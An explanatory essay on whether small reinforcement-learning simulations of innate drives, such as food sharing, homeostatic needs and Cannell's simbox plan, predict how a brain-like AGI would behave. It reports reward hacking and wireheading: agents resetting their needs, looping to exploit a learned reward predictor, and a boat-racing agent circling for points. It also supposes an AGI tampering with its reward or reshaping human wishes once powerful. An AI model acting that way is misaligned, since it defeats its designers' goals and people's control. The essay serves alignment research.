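# Do simulations with current reinforcement-learning algorithms predict how a brain-like AGI would behave?

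## What is tested, and what the tests are meant to predict

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect more of a numerical reward. Some researchers use these agents as simple models of people and animals. They take a drive that seems innate in people or animals, such as hunger or concern for others, write it into the agent's reward, let the agent learn in a small simulated world, and record what it does. These experiments could also be used in AI safety. Engineers may one day build a machine with human-level general ability (an artificial general intelligence, or AGI) that learns and thinks by principles similar to the brain's. They would have to decide what this brain-like AGI finds rewarding, and testing a choice on small agents looks like an easy way to learn in advance where it would lead.

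Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, simulated two agents, only one of which could reach food. That agent ate and rarely shared when its reward depended only on its own energy, but it learned to hand food over once its reward also depended on its partner's energy. We can't test whether a brain-like AGI with the same reward would care about people, because no such AGI exists. Any answer has to be inferred from the simulated agents, and it is only as reliable as the premises about what they and the AGI have in common.

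### How a reinforcement learner works

At each time step, the agent is in some state, takes an action, and gets a reward and a new state. In the food-sharing task, the state is the two agents' energy levels, each high or low, and the actions are to eat the food or pass it. The reward function is the rule that turns what happens to the agent, or inside it, into the number the agent is trained to increase. An innate drive is a part of the reward function that evolution or a programmer fixes before learning starts. Examples are pain and, if people are born with it, pleasure at another's relief.

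An action that pays now may cost more later, so the agent learns to increase a sum over the future, the discounted return:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k+1}$$

Here $r_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at time $t$. The discount factor $\gamma$, which is at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. Yoshida and Man set it at 0.99, so a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent as much as an immediate one, and a reward 1,000 steps away counts for almost nothing.

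The agent's way of choosing is its policy, written $\pi$: for each state, an action or a set of probabilities over actions. Learning searches for the policy with the highest expected return. Many methods also learn a value function, which estimates the return that will follow from a given state if the agent keeps to its policy:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\,G_t \mid s_t = s\,\right]$$

Reward and value are easy to confuse. Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, gives the example of a car too weak to drive straight up a hill. The reward is −1 at every time step until the car reaches the goal, so it doesn't show which positions are better than others. The value function does, because it amounts to an estimate of the time left to reach the goal. But the agent has to learn that estimate from experience, so in a situation unlike any it has encountered,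 the reward it expects can differ from what the reward function would give.

The learning algorithm is the procedure that changes the agent in response to reward and experience. Its learning rule determines how each connection or stored value changes after an experience. Yoshida and Man used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common algorithm that makes an action more likely if it turned out better than the value function predicted, and limits how far each update can shift the policy. Such an agent is model-free, meaning that it learns which actions have led to reward without predicting what those actions will cause.

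A model-based agent learns a world model, which predicts the consequences of actions, and uses those predictions to choose what to do. A child does this when, after burning a hand on a stove, she imagines touching it again and keeps away. If the hungry partner is moved to another cage, a model-free agent will generally need new trials, while a model-based agent that knows where the partner went can work out a route before taking a step.

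### The machine in question

The idea of brain-like AGI used in this debate comes from Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher. In *A new version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety” is out!* (2026), Byrnes describes it as an AGI algorithm that uses principles of learning and cognition similar to the human brain's, and holds that the brain runs a "yet-to-be-invented variation on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning". On this account, engineers do not yet have a working algorithm of this kind.

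*Two subsystems* (Byrnes, 2026) divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. In this account, the Learning Subsystem takes up more than 90 per cent of the brain's volume and includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. Its outputs are useless to the animal early in life and improve only through learning. The Steering Subsystem, essentially the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains genetically specified rules. Some of these rules control behaviour directly. For instance, mice seem to have a brainstem circuit that detects an approaching bird and makes them flee, with no learning required. Other rules produce signals that train the Learning Subsystem, the most important of which is reward. Byrnes uses these training signals to explain why squirrels learn to bury nuts and humans learn to seek status, although their learning machinery is broadly alike.

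Byrnes argues in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (2026) that the genome gives even an "untrained" part of the brain its learning algorithms, large-scale wiring and settings such as learning rates, but no learned content. A neural network with random starting weights also begins with a learning algorithm, a structure and settings but no learned content, as do the small agents in the simulations.

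A brain-like AGI would have the same division, except that programmers would write its Steering Subsystem. Byrnes suspects that a learner needs something like curiosity early on to become generally intelligent. Social drives seem optional, since high-functioning sociopaths seem to lack some of them but are still intelligent. Byrnes therefore expects that a brain-like AGI would not have human social drives unless researchers figure out how those drives work and persuade developers to include them. The simulations matter because programmers would choose the drives, and a proposed drive has to be shown to work before they include it, which for now can only be tried on small agents.

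Neuroscientists dispute this picture of the brain, starting with the claim about the cortex. Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker think that evolution built specialised modules into it. Others speak of "evolutionary pretraining", meaning that the cortex starts out partly trained. Byrnes has support from the computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly, and from evidence that the cortex does not yet control newborns' movements. This evidence is hard to interpret, because a three-month-old has already had about four million waking seconds to learn, and learning may begin in the womb. Byrnes says his greatest source of confidence is that the hypothesis keeps explaining other facts about the mind well. That is a reason to take it seriously, but a sceptic will want a test that it could have failed.

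Byrnes's theory has some outside support. An essayist in the magazine Asterisk, who had proposed in 2016 that evolution gave the brain many specific training signals, cites a 2023 study of the mouse brain that found a disproportionate share of the distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if evolution put most of its species-specific rules there. The same essayist calls the theory "far from validated in its details". Byrnes responds fairly convincingly to another common complaint, that his theory is the discredited "triune brain" (a reptilian core with newer layers on top) under a new name. He says the earliest vertebrates already had simple versions of both subsystems, so neither is the "old" one.

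The phrase "reinforcement learning" is contentious. Byrnes uses it broadly, for any system in which good outcomes make the behaviour that led to them more likely. Some neuroscientists object that the phrase suggests the brain maximises an exponentially discounted sum, as in the formula above. If they are right, the discounted return used in the simulations may have no exact counterpart in a brain-like AGI.

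If the cortex comes pretrained, a simulated agent that starts from random weights lacks something that shapes how a real brain responds to its drives, and a machine faithful to the brain would need it too. If AGI turns out to be a large language model without a brain-like architecture, as many AI researchers expect, the whole question is moot.

### What the simulations copy

In Byrnes's schema, the reward function, learning algorithm and environment together produce behaviour. An adult's jealousy, for example, depends on whatever innate circuits give rise to it, how the brain learns, and the culture the person grew up in.

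Changing only the reward function can completely change the result. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that mastered board games through self-play. It gets +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If the signs were swapped, the same algorithm on the same board would become superb at losing, which in a game like Othello is an entirely different skill. A researcher who tests an innate drive on small agents instead keeps the reward function, substitutes a current algorithm for the unknown algorithm of a brain-like AGI, and hopes that the substitution does not matter much.

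The environment changes as well. Byrnes points out that programmers could choose only the "childhood" of a brain-like AGI. It would go on learning after release, so the real world, which nobody can design, would become part of its training.

Even the reward function transfers less directly than the schema implies. In Yoshida and Man's basic set-up, the simulator feeds the partner's true energy level into the reward as a number. A Steering Subsystem has no such number, and it has no access to learned concepts like "my colleague is hungry" unless some mechanism connects them to its own simple signals. Byrnes, in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), calls this a symbol grounding problem. Yoshida and Man took a step towards solving it in a later experiment, where the agent had to infer its partner's state from outward expressions. Saying that an AGI has "the same drive" as a simulated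 agent therefore assumes that someone has solved this problem without changing the drive.

### Four claims a simulation might support

How much the substitutions matter depends on what one wants to conclude. Let $B(R, A, E)$ be the amount of some behaviour, such as helping, that a learner ends up showing when it has reward function $R$, learning algorithm $A$ and environment $E$. The simulation measures $B$ for one small agent. The AGI would have a different algorithm, $A'$, and a different environment, $E'$.

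The most demanding claim is that $B(R, A', E')$ is close to $B(R, A, E)$, meaning that a behaviour appears in a similar amount in both cases. In one of Yoshida and Man's environments, pairs survived for about 2,800 steps when the agent with access to food both shared its partner's distress and could infer its partner's state, compared with about 340 when it could only infer that state. Nobody would expect those figures to hold for an AGI, since they depend on details such as how fast energy drains in that environment. But looser claims about amount are common, such as "An AGI with this drive would mostly treat people well." People who ask whether an AGI would care about people are usually asking about amount too, since they hope for more than a slight concern that gives way whenever something else is more rewarding.

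A claim about order asks for less. It says that if drive $R_1$ yields more helping than drive $R_2$ in the small agent, it will do so in the AGI too:

$$B(R_1, A, E) > B(R_2, A, E) \;\Rightarrow\; B(R_1, A', E') > B(R_2, A', E')$$

A simulation can predict a ranking correctly even if it gets every amount wrong. Yoshida and Man find that agents with the partner-regarding reward share more selectively if they can also see the partner's energy. This is a ranking, although it compares agents that have the same drive and different information. A ranking of two drives can fail to hold for a stronger learner that can exploit only one of them. For example, one agent might be rewarded when its partner is fed and another when its partner looks fed. If the only actions are eating food and passing it, both agents will pass food and the two drives will seem equally good. A learner with more options might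 find a way to make a hungry partner look content. That would be reward hacking, which means getting high reward in a way the designer did not want, and the small agents' behavior would have given no warning of it.

In *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, the first version of the food-sharing work, Yoshida and Man (2024) claim that agents that regulate only their own bodies need an added link to the partner's state before they will share. This claim of necessity covers all learners, but the experiments tested only one algorithm, so on their own they would support it weakly. Yoshida and Man also argue that passing food in this task always risks lowering the agent's own energy, so an agent with a purely selfish reward does best to eat every time. This argument depends on the reward and the environment but not on the algorithm, so it applies to any learner good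 enough to find the best policy.

Byrnes similarly argues that MuZero, a game-playing program that learns its own world model, would act at random forever and never start fighting for justice if its reward were always zero. Such necessity claims can apply to a machine that nobody has built, but they depend on the environment. A selfish agent might have good reason to share if its partner could return the favour. The claims also assume that the agent maximises reward competently, and a learner that misjudges which actions earn reward could share by mistake.

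The least demanding claim is that a certain success or failure is possible, and one case is enough to show it. Yoshida and Man's agents show that a reward tied to a partner's condition can produce helping, even though the act of handing over food is not itself rewarded. An example of failure is an agent playing the boat-racing game Coast Runners, which learned to collect points by driving in circles when its designers wanted it to finish the course. Concluding that a brain-like AGI could fail in the same way requires only the modest inference that the loophole lies in the reward function and that a more capable learner could find it too. How often it would do so is again a question about amount.

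## What simulated agents with innate drives have done so far

The food-sharing task copies an experiment on brown capuchin monkeys. Two monkeys sat on either side of a mesh, only one of them could reach food, and that one chose to share. Yoshida and Man looked for a minimal reward that would make an artificial agent do the same. They used a homeostatic reward, which pays an agent for bringing an internal quantity, here energy, closer to a set point. If $D$ is the agent's need, a measure of how far energy is from the set point, the reward is the amount by which need falls in one step:

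$$r_{t+1} = \beta\,(D_t - D_{t+1}), \qquad D = D_{\text{self}} + w\,D_{\text{partner}}$$

Here $\beta$ is a scaling constant, and $w$, the weight on the partner's need, is 0 for a selfish agent and 0.5 for a coupled one. In the food-sharing task, need is about 0.05 when energy is high and about 3 when it is low. A hungry agent therefore gets a reward of roughly $2.9\beta$ for eating, and a coupled agent gets half of that for feeding a hungry partner.

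Yoshida and Man ran four versions of the food-sharing task, 20 times each, with the coupling on or off and the partner's energy visible or hidden. Seeing that the partner was hungry did not lead uncoupled agents to share. Coupled agents that could not see the partner's energy passed food so often that the partner seldom ran low. Only coupled agents helped in the two other environments, a five-cell corridor where the agent has to carry food to its partner and an open field where both agents move about. The networks were tiny, with layers of 16 units trained for 25,000 steps in the food-sharing task and layers of 64 units trained for 20 million steps in the open field.

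Helping also required very little sacrifice. An agent that passes food in the food-sharing task has a one in ten chance of running low itself, and it can eat at the next step. A weight far below 0.5 would probably have been enough to produce helping, so the result is weak evidence of how a coupled agent would behave if helping required a large sacrifice.

### Could a selfish agent learn to help?

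Helping might not require the coupling where a partner can help in return, but Yoshida and Man's simulations give partners almost no chance to do so. In the food-sharing task and the corridor, the partner can't act at all. In the open field, an agent that runs very low on energy can't move until the other brings it food. Accidents also strand healthy agents at random, so two selfish agents might seem to gain from rescuing each other.

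The numbers make it a bad bargain. Each agent has a probability $p$ of 0.0005 of an accident at each step, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99. The prospect of a rescue after the agent's next accident is worth less than 5 per cent of the same relief today:

$$\frac{p}{1-\gamma(1-p)} = \frac{0.0005}{1-0.99 \times 0.9995} \approx 0.048$$

Accidents also happen only while both agents can move, so a selfish agent is safe from them as long as it leaves its partner stranded.

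Reciprocity could benefit a selfish agent in a different environment. Suppose a returned favour gives the agent twice the reward it gave up to help. With the same discount factor, the agent gains by helping if the favour is returned within 68 steps. It would have to remember helping and connect that with the later reward, which is hard for a small model-free learner and presumably easier for a brain-like AGI. Trade, at least, can emerge among reinforcement learners, as in *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023).

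The "only" could be wrong even without reciprocity, because whether a selfish agent has reason to share depends on how its reward counts its own welfare. If the partner starves, the episode ends for both agents. Under Yoshida and Man's reward, a well-fed selfish agent loses nothing when this happens, because it has no need left to reduce. If it instead received a point for every step it stayed well fed, its partner's death would end those rewards, giving it a selfish reason to share.

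The experiments and the argument behind them support the narrower claim that a competent agent won't help a partner who can do nothing in return if it is rewarded only for reducing its own need. That should hold for a brain-like AGI in the same position. But people can return an AGI's help or switch it off, so helpful behaviour would not by itself show that the AGI had a drive to care about them.

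### When relief is free

Homeostatic rewards appeal to some safety researchers because they are bounded, so an agent that has met its needs gains nothing by going further. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) tested whether this bound protects against reward hacking. The agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in MiniGrid, a collection of small puzzle worlds. It earned reward for finishing and for relieving three slowly growing needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Metoyer trained the agent, a small convolutional network, with PPO for 2 million steps.

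In Metoyer's first puzzle, 71 of 80 runs learned the solution. When Metoyer added an action that reset all three of the agent's needs to zero, only 2 of 80 did. In a second puzzle, adding such an action reduced successes from 20 out of 20 to none. Using such an action is a form of wireheading, in which an agent tampers with the source of its reward instead of doing what the designer wanted to encourage.

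Yet the reward does not favour giving up on the puzzle. Every rise in need costs the agent as much reward as the matching fall earns, so over an episode of $T$ steps only the first and last levels of need count:

$$(D_0 - D_1) + (D_1 - D_2) + \dots + (D_{T-1} - D_T) = D_0 - D_T \le D_0$$

Metoyer proves that an agent that never finishes can earn at most the starting need $D_0$, which is 0.75 here, even with discounting. In each of the 200 layouts Metoyer checked, pressing the reset once or twice and then solving the puzzle would have earned at least 1.46. The trained agents earned about 0.7, and their choices were close to random. Metoyer concludes that PPO had failed to learn the task, rather than learned to exploit the reset well.

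One likely reason is that an agent with no needs gets no reward for picking up the key or opening the door, steps that would guide it to the goal. But that can't be the whole explanation, because 11 of 20 runs succeeded with only a reward for finishing, compared with 1 of 20 when the agent could reset its needs. Adding a penalty of 0.1 per press brought success back to 20 of 20.

The claim is only that a bounded reward can fail when PPO is the learner. It gives little reason to expect the same failure in a brain-like AGI, because a learner that found the best policy would press the button once or twice and then solve the puzzle.

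Agents' behaviour also depended on advantage normalisation, a PPO setting that rescales estimates of how much better or worse each action was than expected. When needs grew faster, some agents kept dropping the key and picking it up again to collect the relief. At one growth rate, 9 of 20 runs ended this way with the setting on and none of 20 with it off, although the reward function was the same. Metoyer had not predicted this effect before first seeing it. Of the 23 hypotheses Metoyer fixed before testing them, 9 failed, even though Metoyer knew the reward, the algorithm and the world exactly.

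### Drives found by search

Evolution selected animal drives by their results, and a programmer could select an agent's drives the same way. Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, searched for rewards built from four needs: to see something new, to pick an object up, to drop one, and to work a door or box. Each need has a weight, an amount of relief and a refill rate, so a candidate reward is a list of twelve numbers. An evolutionary algorithm and a random search each tried 120 candidates, which Metoyer scored by how well PPO agents learned two training puzzles. He then took the best candidate from each method and trained new agents on those two puzzles and on a third not used in the search.

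The table gives the average success rate over all of training and, in brackets, how many of 20 runs were solving the puzzle reliably by the end. "Novelty" is a standard bonus for unfamiliar views.

| Reward | Key and door (training) | Unlock and pick up (training) | Locked corridor (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary search | 0.837 (20) | 0.349 (8) | 0.457 (4) |
| Random search | 0.867 (20) | 0.294 (3) | 0.298 (0) |
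| Satiation, designed by hand | 0.903 (20) | 0.073 (1) | 0.768 (20) |
| Novelty | 0.603 (17) | 0.006 (0) | 0.064 (0) |
| Finishing only | 0.286 (8) | 0.003 (0) | 0.004 (0) |

Metoyer's main claim is that the reward from the evolutionary search ranked above the random-search reward, novelty and the plain task reward on the held-out puzzle. This is evidence that the reward transfers, but only to one new environment and with the same learning algorithm.

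The table also gives reason to distrust rankings, because the hand-designed reward did much better than the evolved one in the corridor and much worse on "unlock and pick up". This is partly because Metoyer had designed the reward to respond to the key and the locked door in the corridor, but to any object or door on the other puzzle. Rankings from few runs were even less reliable. All three finalists from the evolutionary search scored above all three from the random search with three runs per puzzle, but the order reversed completely with ten fresh runs per puzzle.

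Metoyer then retrained agents with the evolved reward on the key-and-door puzzle and let them press a reset without penalty. Average success fell from 0.829 to 0.136, lower than with no innate drives. Metoyer had predicted a collapse before the test, since a press would reward the agent for all its remaining need at once. So a finding about one reward carried over to another, again with the algorithm unchanged. The search could not have guarded against this failure, because no candidate reward had been tested with a reset. Someone who picks drives for an AGI by testing them in small worlds would have the same problem with any option that exists only outside those worlds.

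### Keeping a carer's values

Concern for others may not have to be innate, and could begin as a wish for approval. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024), in *Value Internalization*, simulated a learner whose carer rewards it for a while and then leaves. On a five-by-five grid, the agent receives a penalty of 0.045 for each step forward and a reward of 0.4 from the carer when it reaches a green square. A PPO agent learned to go to the square during 6,000 episodes of at most 20 steps, but soon stopped going once the carer had left. Stopping maximizes the remaining reward, because steps are still penalized and reaching the square no longer earns anything. A more capable learner that kept learning from the same reward should therefore stop too.

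Rong and Kleiman-Weiner then added a second network, with the same architecture as the one that chose actions. It learned to predict the carer's reward, and its predictions took over when the carer left:

$$U = R_e + P\,R_s + (1-P)\,R_i$$

$R_e$ is the reward from the environment, $R_s$ the carer's reward and $R_i$ the predicted reward. $P$ is 1 while the carer is present and 0 after the carer leaves. Over ten runs, agents with this network did as well after the carer left as agents whose carer had stayed. After training with one obstacle, they also learned from the predicted reward to cope with five, and did about as well as agents that still received the real reward.

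The method also worked for helping. In another set of grids, a boulder blocked a second agent's path to its goal, and the carer rewarded the learner when that agent reached the goal. The learner kept clearing the path in new grids after the carer had left.

But an agent can exploit a predicted reward. When Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained the predictor on a twelfth of the data, the agents reached the green square less and less often after the carer left, even as their predicted reward rose. Some had learned to move in loops that the predictor scored highly. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner also warn that if the carer gave its reward when the boulder moved, the agent would learn to value moving boulders rather than the other agent's success.

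This shows that a learner can keep a socially taught goal without further reward from the carer. The only innate part of the reward function is the wish for the carer's approval, and the rest comes from an extra network that the programmers added. The result would therefore apply to a brain-like AGI only if the AGI had something that did the same job as that network.

### aintelope and its benchmarks

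These studies start from homeostasis or social learning, and none of them tries to model the brain as Byrnes describes it. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, he argues that even the human desires for compassion and justice come, directly or indirectly, from innate drives. A small group called aintelope formed in 2022 to model the brain this way and see whether a few simulated instincts could produce behaviour that reflects such desires. It collected more than 60 candidate instincts. The group relied on volunteers until September 2023. In a February 2024 status report, it described a simulated savanna and work on agents with several instincts at once, but gave no experimental results.

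*From homeostasis to resource sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) tested three standard model-free algorithms, PPO, DQN and A2C, on a set of benchmarks using a map with five by five usable cells. Training lasted about a million steps, and Pihlakas repeated it 100 times for each task. When more food was always better, DQN scored about 19.9, as well as a program with handwritten rules. When the agent had to keep its food level within a range, all three algorithms scored between −90 and −93, about the same as an agent acting at random (−91), while the handwritten rules scored 8.

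In the food-sharing benchmark, two agents need the same food tile, and each earns a cooperation score when it lets the other eat. This rewards sharing directly, whereas Yoshida and Man rewarded only the partner's relief. The trained agents still did hardly better than random when the layout changed between episodes, scoring from −82 to −90. When the layout stayed the same in training and testing, the best PPO version scored −4 and the best DQN version −6, compared with 48.5 for the handwritten rules. This small change to the environment affected the scores more than the choice between PPO and DQN did.

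These scores are not evidence about the drives, because an agent that has not learned to keep itself fed cannot show what a competent learner would do with the same reward. They also don't show that PPO can't handle homeostatic rewards, since the coupled agents in Yoshida and Man's small simulated worlds regulated energy well. Average scores can also hide occasional failures. Pihlakas saw DQN agents that did notably well in 95 per cent of trials and failed badly in the other 5 per cent.

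Later work moved further from Byrnes's framework. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) gave similar balancing tasks to two language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, in ten runs of 100 steps each. The models often acted sensibly for tens of steps, then began to push one quantity ever higher, even though their scores showed the harm. The models were not trained on the drives and only read their past scores as text, so the failures are evidence about two now outdated language models, not about how a drive affects a learner. By 2026, aintelope's founder, Gunnar Zarncke, was working on a method for detecting agents inside complex systems, according to his Foresight Institute profile.

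The reinforcement learners in the benchmarks differ from Byrnes's account of the brain in two main ways. They learn no world model, and they don't have to solve the symbol grounding problem, because the simulator computes the cooperation score from its record of who ate. The benchmarks therefore don't test whether a few simple innate signals could develop into concern for others, which is what aintelope's founders most wanted to see.

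## The case that the results carry over

Some people expect research on innate drives to progress as image recognition did. Image recognition began with small networks and small problems. Researchers kept what worked, made it bigger and tested it again, until programs could name the objects in most photographs. People who expect the same of innate drives believe that an AGI will learn in much the same way as today's agents, so a drive that keeps working as the agents and their worlds grow will probably work in the AGI too. They don't have to believe that a 16-unit network already shows how an AGI would treat people.

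### Altruism as a benchmark problem

The fullest plan of this kind is Jacob Cannell's *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022). A simbox, or simulation sandbox, is a closed virtual world where agents live and learn. Cannell argues that AI became good at vision, speech and games because researchers competed on shared benchmarks, and that they could develop altruistic agents the same way. Engineers already test cars and nuclear weapons in simulation, and he thinks an AGI is probably more dangerous than either.

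A test on one learner is evidence about another only if the two are alike. Cannell expects them to be alike because he thinks that evolution pushed brains close to the physical limits of efficiency, and that engineers who pursue efficiency will arrive at a similar design. As evidence, he points out that large networks trained to predict images or words match activity in the corresponding parts of the cortex, and that larger networks generally match it better. The brain also seems to compute reward-prediction errors, as many reinforcement learners do.

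But even if AGI ends up brain-like, its algorithms may not be close to today's. In *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* (2022), Byrnes agrees with Cannell that successful AGI projects will converge on brain-like methods, but he expects those methods to differ more from current deep learning than Cannell does. Cannell also doubted in 2022 that transformers, the networks behind language models, would reach AGI without changes, because they were poorly suited to long trains of thought. Language models have improved a lot since then, but on his account a finding about today's small agents would still have to hold after some change of algorithm.

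Cannell has a particular kind of agent in mind. It starts out selfish, with a drive for empowerment, which roughly means keeping many options open. In the standard definition, the empowerment of a state $s$ is the greatest amount of information that the agent's action $A$ can carry about the next state $S'$:

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S' \mid s)$$

An agent has two bits of empowerment if it has four actions that reliably lead to four different places, and zero bits if its actions make no difference.

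This drive gives the agent a reason to explore and learn a world model. If it lives among other agents, it has to predict them, so its world model will eventually include what they want. The hard part is the symbol grounding problem, since programmers can't know in advance where in the network that knowledge will form.

Cannell thinks evolution solved the problem with crude innate detectors. Babies, for example, seem to be born with a detector for something like a smiley face. It detects faces poorly, but it responds at roughly the same times as the better detector that the cortex learns later, so the brain can use it to find the better one. An AGI could similarly use a crude signal of another's wellbeing to find its own learned estimate of what others want. That estimate would then gradually replace the AGI's selfish drive as it matured.

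Part of this has worked on a small scale. In a 2021 study by Franzmeyer and colleagues, which Cannell cites, agents learned to help others by increasing the others' empowerment. Cannell says the study proves the basic idea in simple environments, but warns that its methods may not scale. The agents also had no complex world model, so the study didn't test how to connect one to the reward.

### From small agents to large ones

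Cannell would start with text adventures run by a language model, go on to worlds like Minecraft, and end with rich fantasy worlds where human-level agents grow up, cooperate and compete. Researchers would put the agents in situations where their choices matter to others, and human judges would score their altruism. The judges could inspect the agents' thoughts. The agents would never know about the scores, so they could not learn to please the judges. In one of the final tests, an agent that has won absolute power must choose between keeping it, which leaves every other agent dead, and dying to bring the others back.

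Researchers would carry a design (an architecture and a training method) from one level to the next, training new agents at each level and again in the real world. Cannell hopes that enough of these runs would yield "alignment scaling theories" that predict how a design behaves when it is larger and outside the simulation.

This replaces one long inference, from a small agent to an AGI, with many short ones. The last would be from a human-level agent in a simulation to one in the world, which is much easier to defend than an inference from the food-sharing task. But the most informative tests can't happen until human-level agents exist, and the early ones may mislead. Cannell expects altruism scores to fluctuate as an agent develops, since even very altruistic adults may once have been selfish children. A small agent's selfishness or kindness would therefore be only weak evidence about its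 design.

Timing is another difficulty. Cannell warns that an agent that becomes altruistic too early may learn less or have too poor a model of others, while one that becomes altruistic too late may already be powerful and selfish. The right moment presumably depends on how fast the agent learns, so a setting that works at one level could fail at the next. An alignment scaling theory would have to predict such changes, and Cannell offers no data for one yet.

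### The same code in a different world

Cannell and Byrnes debated these tests in 2022, in the comments on *The Shard Theory Alignment Scheme*, a proposal from the research group Team Shard. Cannell had written that the hard part of building an AGI was finding the right "seed", meaning its architecture and code without any trained weights, and that teams should look for it in sealed simulations. Byrnes replied that he strongly favoured sandbox tests before release but didn't think they were enough. He feared that the same seed code could produce a well-behaved AGI in the sandbox and a dangerous one when given access to the real world.

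Cannell agreed that simulations would not be enough, just as ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs, was not enough to produce machine vision. Someone still had to find a design that worked. He thought researchers could deal with Byrnes's worry by testing a wide enough range of scenarios. He suggested this might even be easier than simulating a nuclear weapon, which requires exact physics, because intelligence and altruism do not depend on such details.

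Byrnes asked whether the simulations would contain real people. He worried that without them the real world would be very unlike the tests, and he asked how they could be included safely. He also doubted that recognising other agents was a simple, universal skill. Simple animatronic robots give him a visceral impression of agency, but an AGI that worked to empower those robots would be doing the wrong thing.

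Cannell answered that people might take part early on, but the simulations could later run without them. The agents would learn to serve the values of many kinds of agent, and then do the same for humans. He suggested that people empathise with animals, and even with imaginary beings, because the brain's mechanism for altruism is very general, perhaps too general. This explains how an AGI could come to care about people it had never met in training, but not what would stop it from caring about the robots as well.

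Byrnes returned to the subject in *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety*, which includes Cannell's replies. Cannell wants to keep his agents ignorant of computers so that they can't suspect they are in a simulation. Byrnes objects that this makes them less like an AGI in the real world, which would know about computers. Cannell replies that human altruism seems to have held up well as the world changed between 0 AD and 2000 AD, and that a useful alignment mechanism should be at least as robust.

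But people in both periods lived among others of roughly equal power, and hardly any of them could tamper with their own reward. An AGI that understood computers might be able to tamper with its own. A single new option can matter a great deal, as it did when Metoyer's agents could reset their own needs.

Some failures might also appear too late for a test to catch. Byrnes argues that an AGI that always wants people to have more options later would not want them to use any up now. It might begin to change what people want only once it had the power to do so. Cannell proposes that the AGI also learn people's short-term wishes, with a limit on how far it may change those wishes.

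Byrnes thinks sandbox tests are most useful when researchers have a theory of why a design should work, because they then know which failures to look for. Cannell says researchers may want such a theory but mostly have to settle for tinkering, which is how deep learning made most of its progress. Tinkering worked there partly because researchers could find and fix an image classifier's mistakes after release. They might not be able to do that with an AGI that behaved well only in the sandbox.

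### Ability and motive

A better-known argument about reinforcement learning may seem to support Cannell's plan. In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton propose that maximising reward in a rich environment is enough to produce the abilities we associate with intelligence. A squirrel rewarded only for avoiding hunger still has to recognise nuts, plan where to bury them, remember where they are and mislead thieves. Silver and his colleagues suggest that even rewarding an agent for collecting round pebbles might lead to general intelligence.

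"Reward is enough" makes a claim about ability and does not claim that small agents predict how large ones will behave. If an AGI that collects pebbles could become as intelligent as one that cares about people, an AGI's intelligence tells us little about its motives. The squirrel example also shows how behaviour can change while a drive stays the same, since hunger might lead a poor learner only to search for nuts but a better one to deceive its neighbours.

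*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) predicts that future agents will learn mainly from their own experience, with rewards based on measurable results. An agent that helps someone get fit might be rewarded according to their heart rate and sleep. Silver and Sutton suggest that people could gradually correct a badly chosen reward when they dislike its effects. This would not require small simulations to forecast the agent's behavior, but the early mistakes would have to be small enough to correct.

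### Do human values form as a network's do?

Quintin Pope comes closer to the claim Cannell needs. He is a leading proponent of shard theory, a perspective on AI alignment that focuses on what AI training and human learning within a lifetime have in common (Filan, 2023). Pope argues that human values form by fairly simple principles, not very different from those of deep learning. The brain learns mostly by predicting its sensory input, with a smaller amount of reinforcement learning to direct behaviour, and developers train language models with a similar mixture. Pope infers from this similarity that few learning processes can produce a powerful mind, since the developers were mostly not trying to copy the brain.

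One of his examples is a taste for ice cream. Innate circuits reward sugar and fat, so eating ice cream makes a person more inclined to seek it out again. The same explanation would work for a simulated agent rewarded for eating.

The PPO agents of Yoshida and Man and of Metoyer learn from reward alone, without the predictive learning that makes up most of Pope's mixture. A language model with some reinforcement learning is trained in both ways, so if Pope is right, it should be a much better guide to a brain-like AGI than those agents.

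Team Shard chose its experiments on similar grounds. The group was trying to train GPT-J, an early open language model, on text adventures. When a critic asked why it used language models, a member replied in the discussion of *The Shard Theory Alignment Scheme* that the group did not expect values formed in very small reinforcement learners to "meaningfully generalize to larger models". Agents in Minecraft played so badly that nobody could tell their values from their mistakes. The group thought that findings about the most powerful networks of the day might hold for later ones. The critic preferred to start with toy models, where the pressures that shape values should be easier to understand.

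Another of Pope's arguments counts against Cannell's last step. People often compare ancestral humans, whose drives led them to have children, with modern humans, who use contraception, and conclude that a trained AI may also go wrong in a new environment. Pope objects that modern humans are new minds, formed by the same learning process from different experience, rather than ancestral minds moved to a new environment. He argues that the behaviour of two such minds usually differs more than the behaviour of one mind in two situations. Cannell's plan would also train a new mind in the real world. If Pope is right, good behaviour in the simbox is weaker evidence about that AGI than it would be if developers released the tested agent itself.

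### Care that grows out of vulnerability

In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) reason from small homeostatic agents to general ones. They start with an agent that can be damaged and die. To survive for long in an unpredictable world, it has to keep its options open, so it needs empowerment, which falls to zero at death. Other agents can add to its options by sharing information and resources, which gives it a reason to look after them. It may come to treat reliable partners as part of itself.

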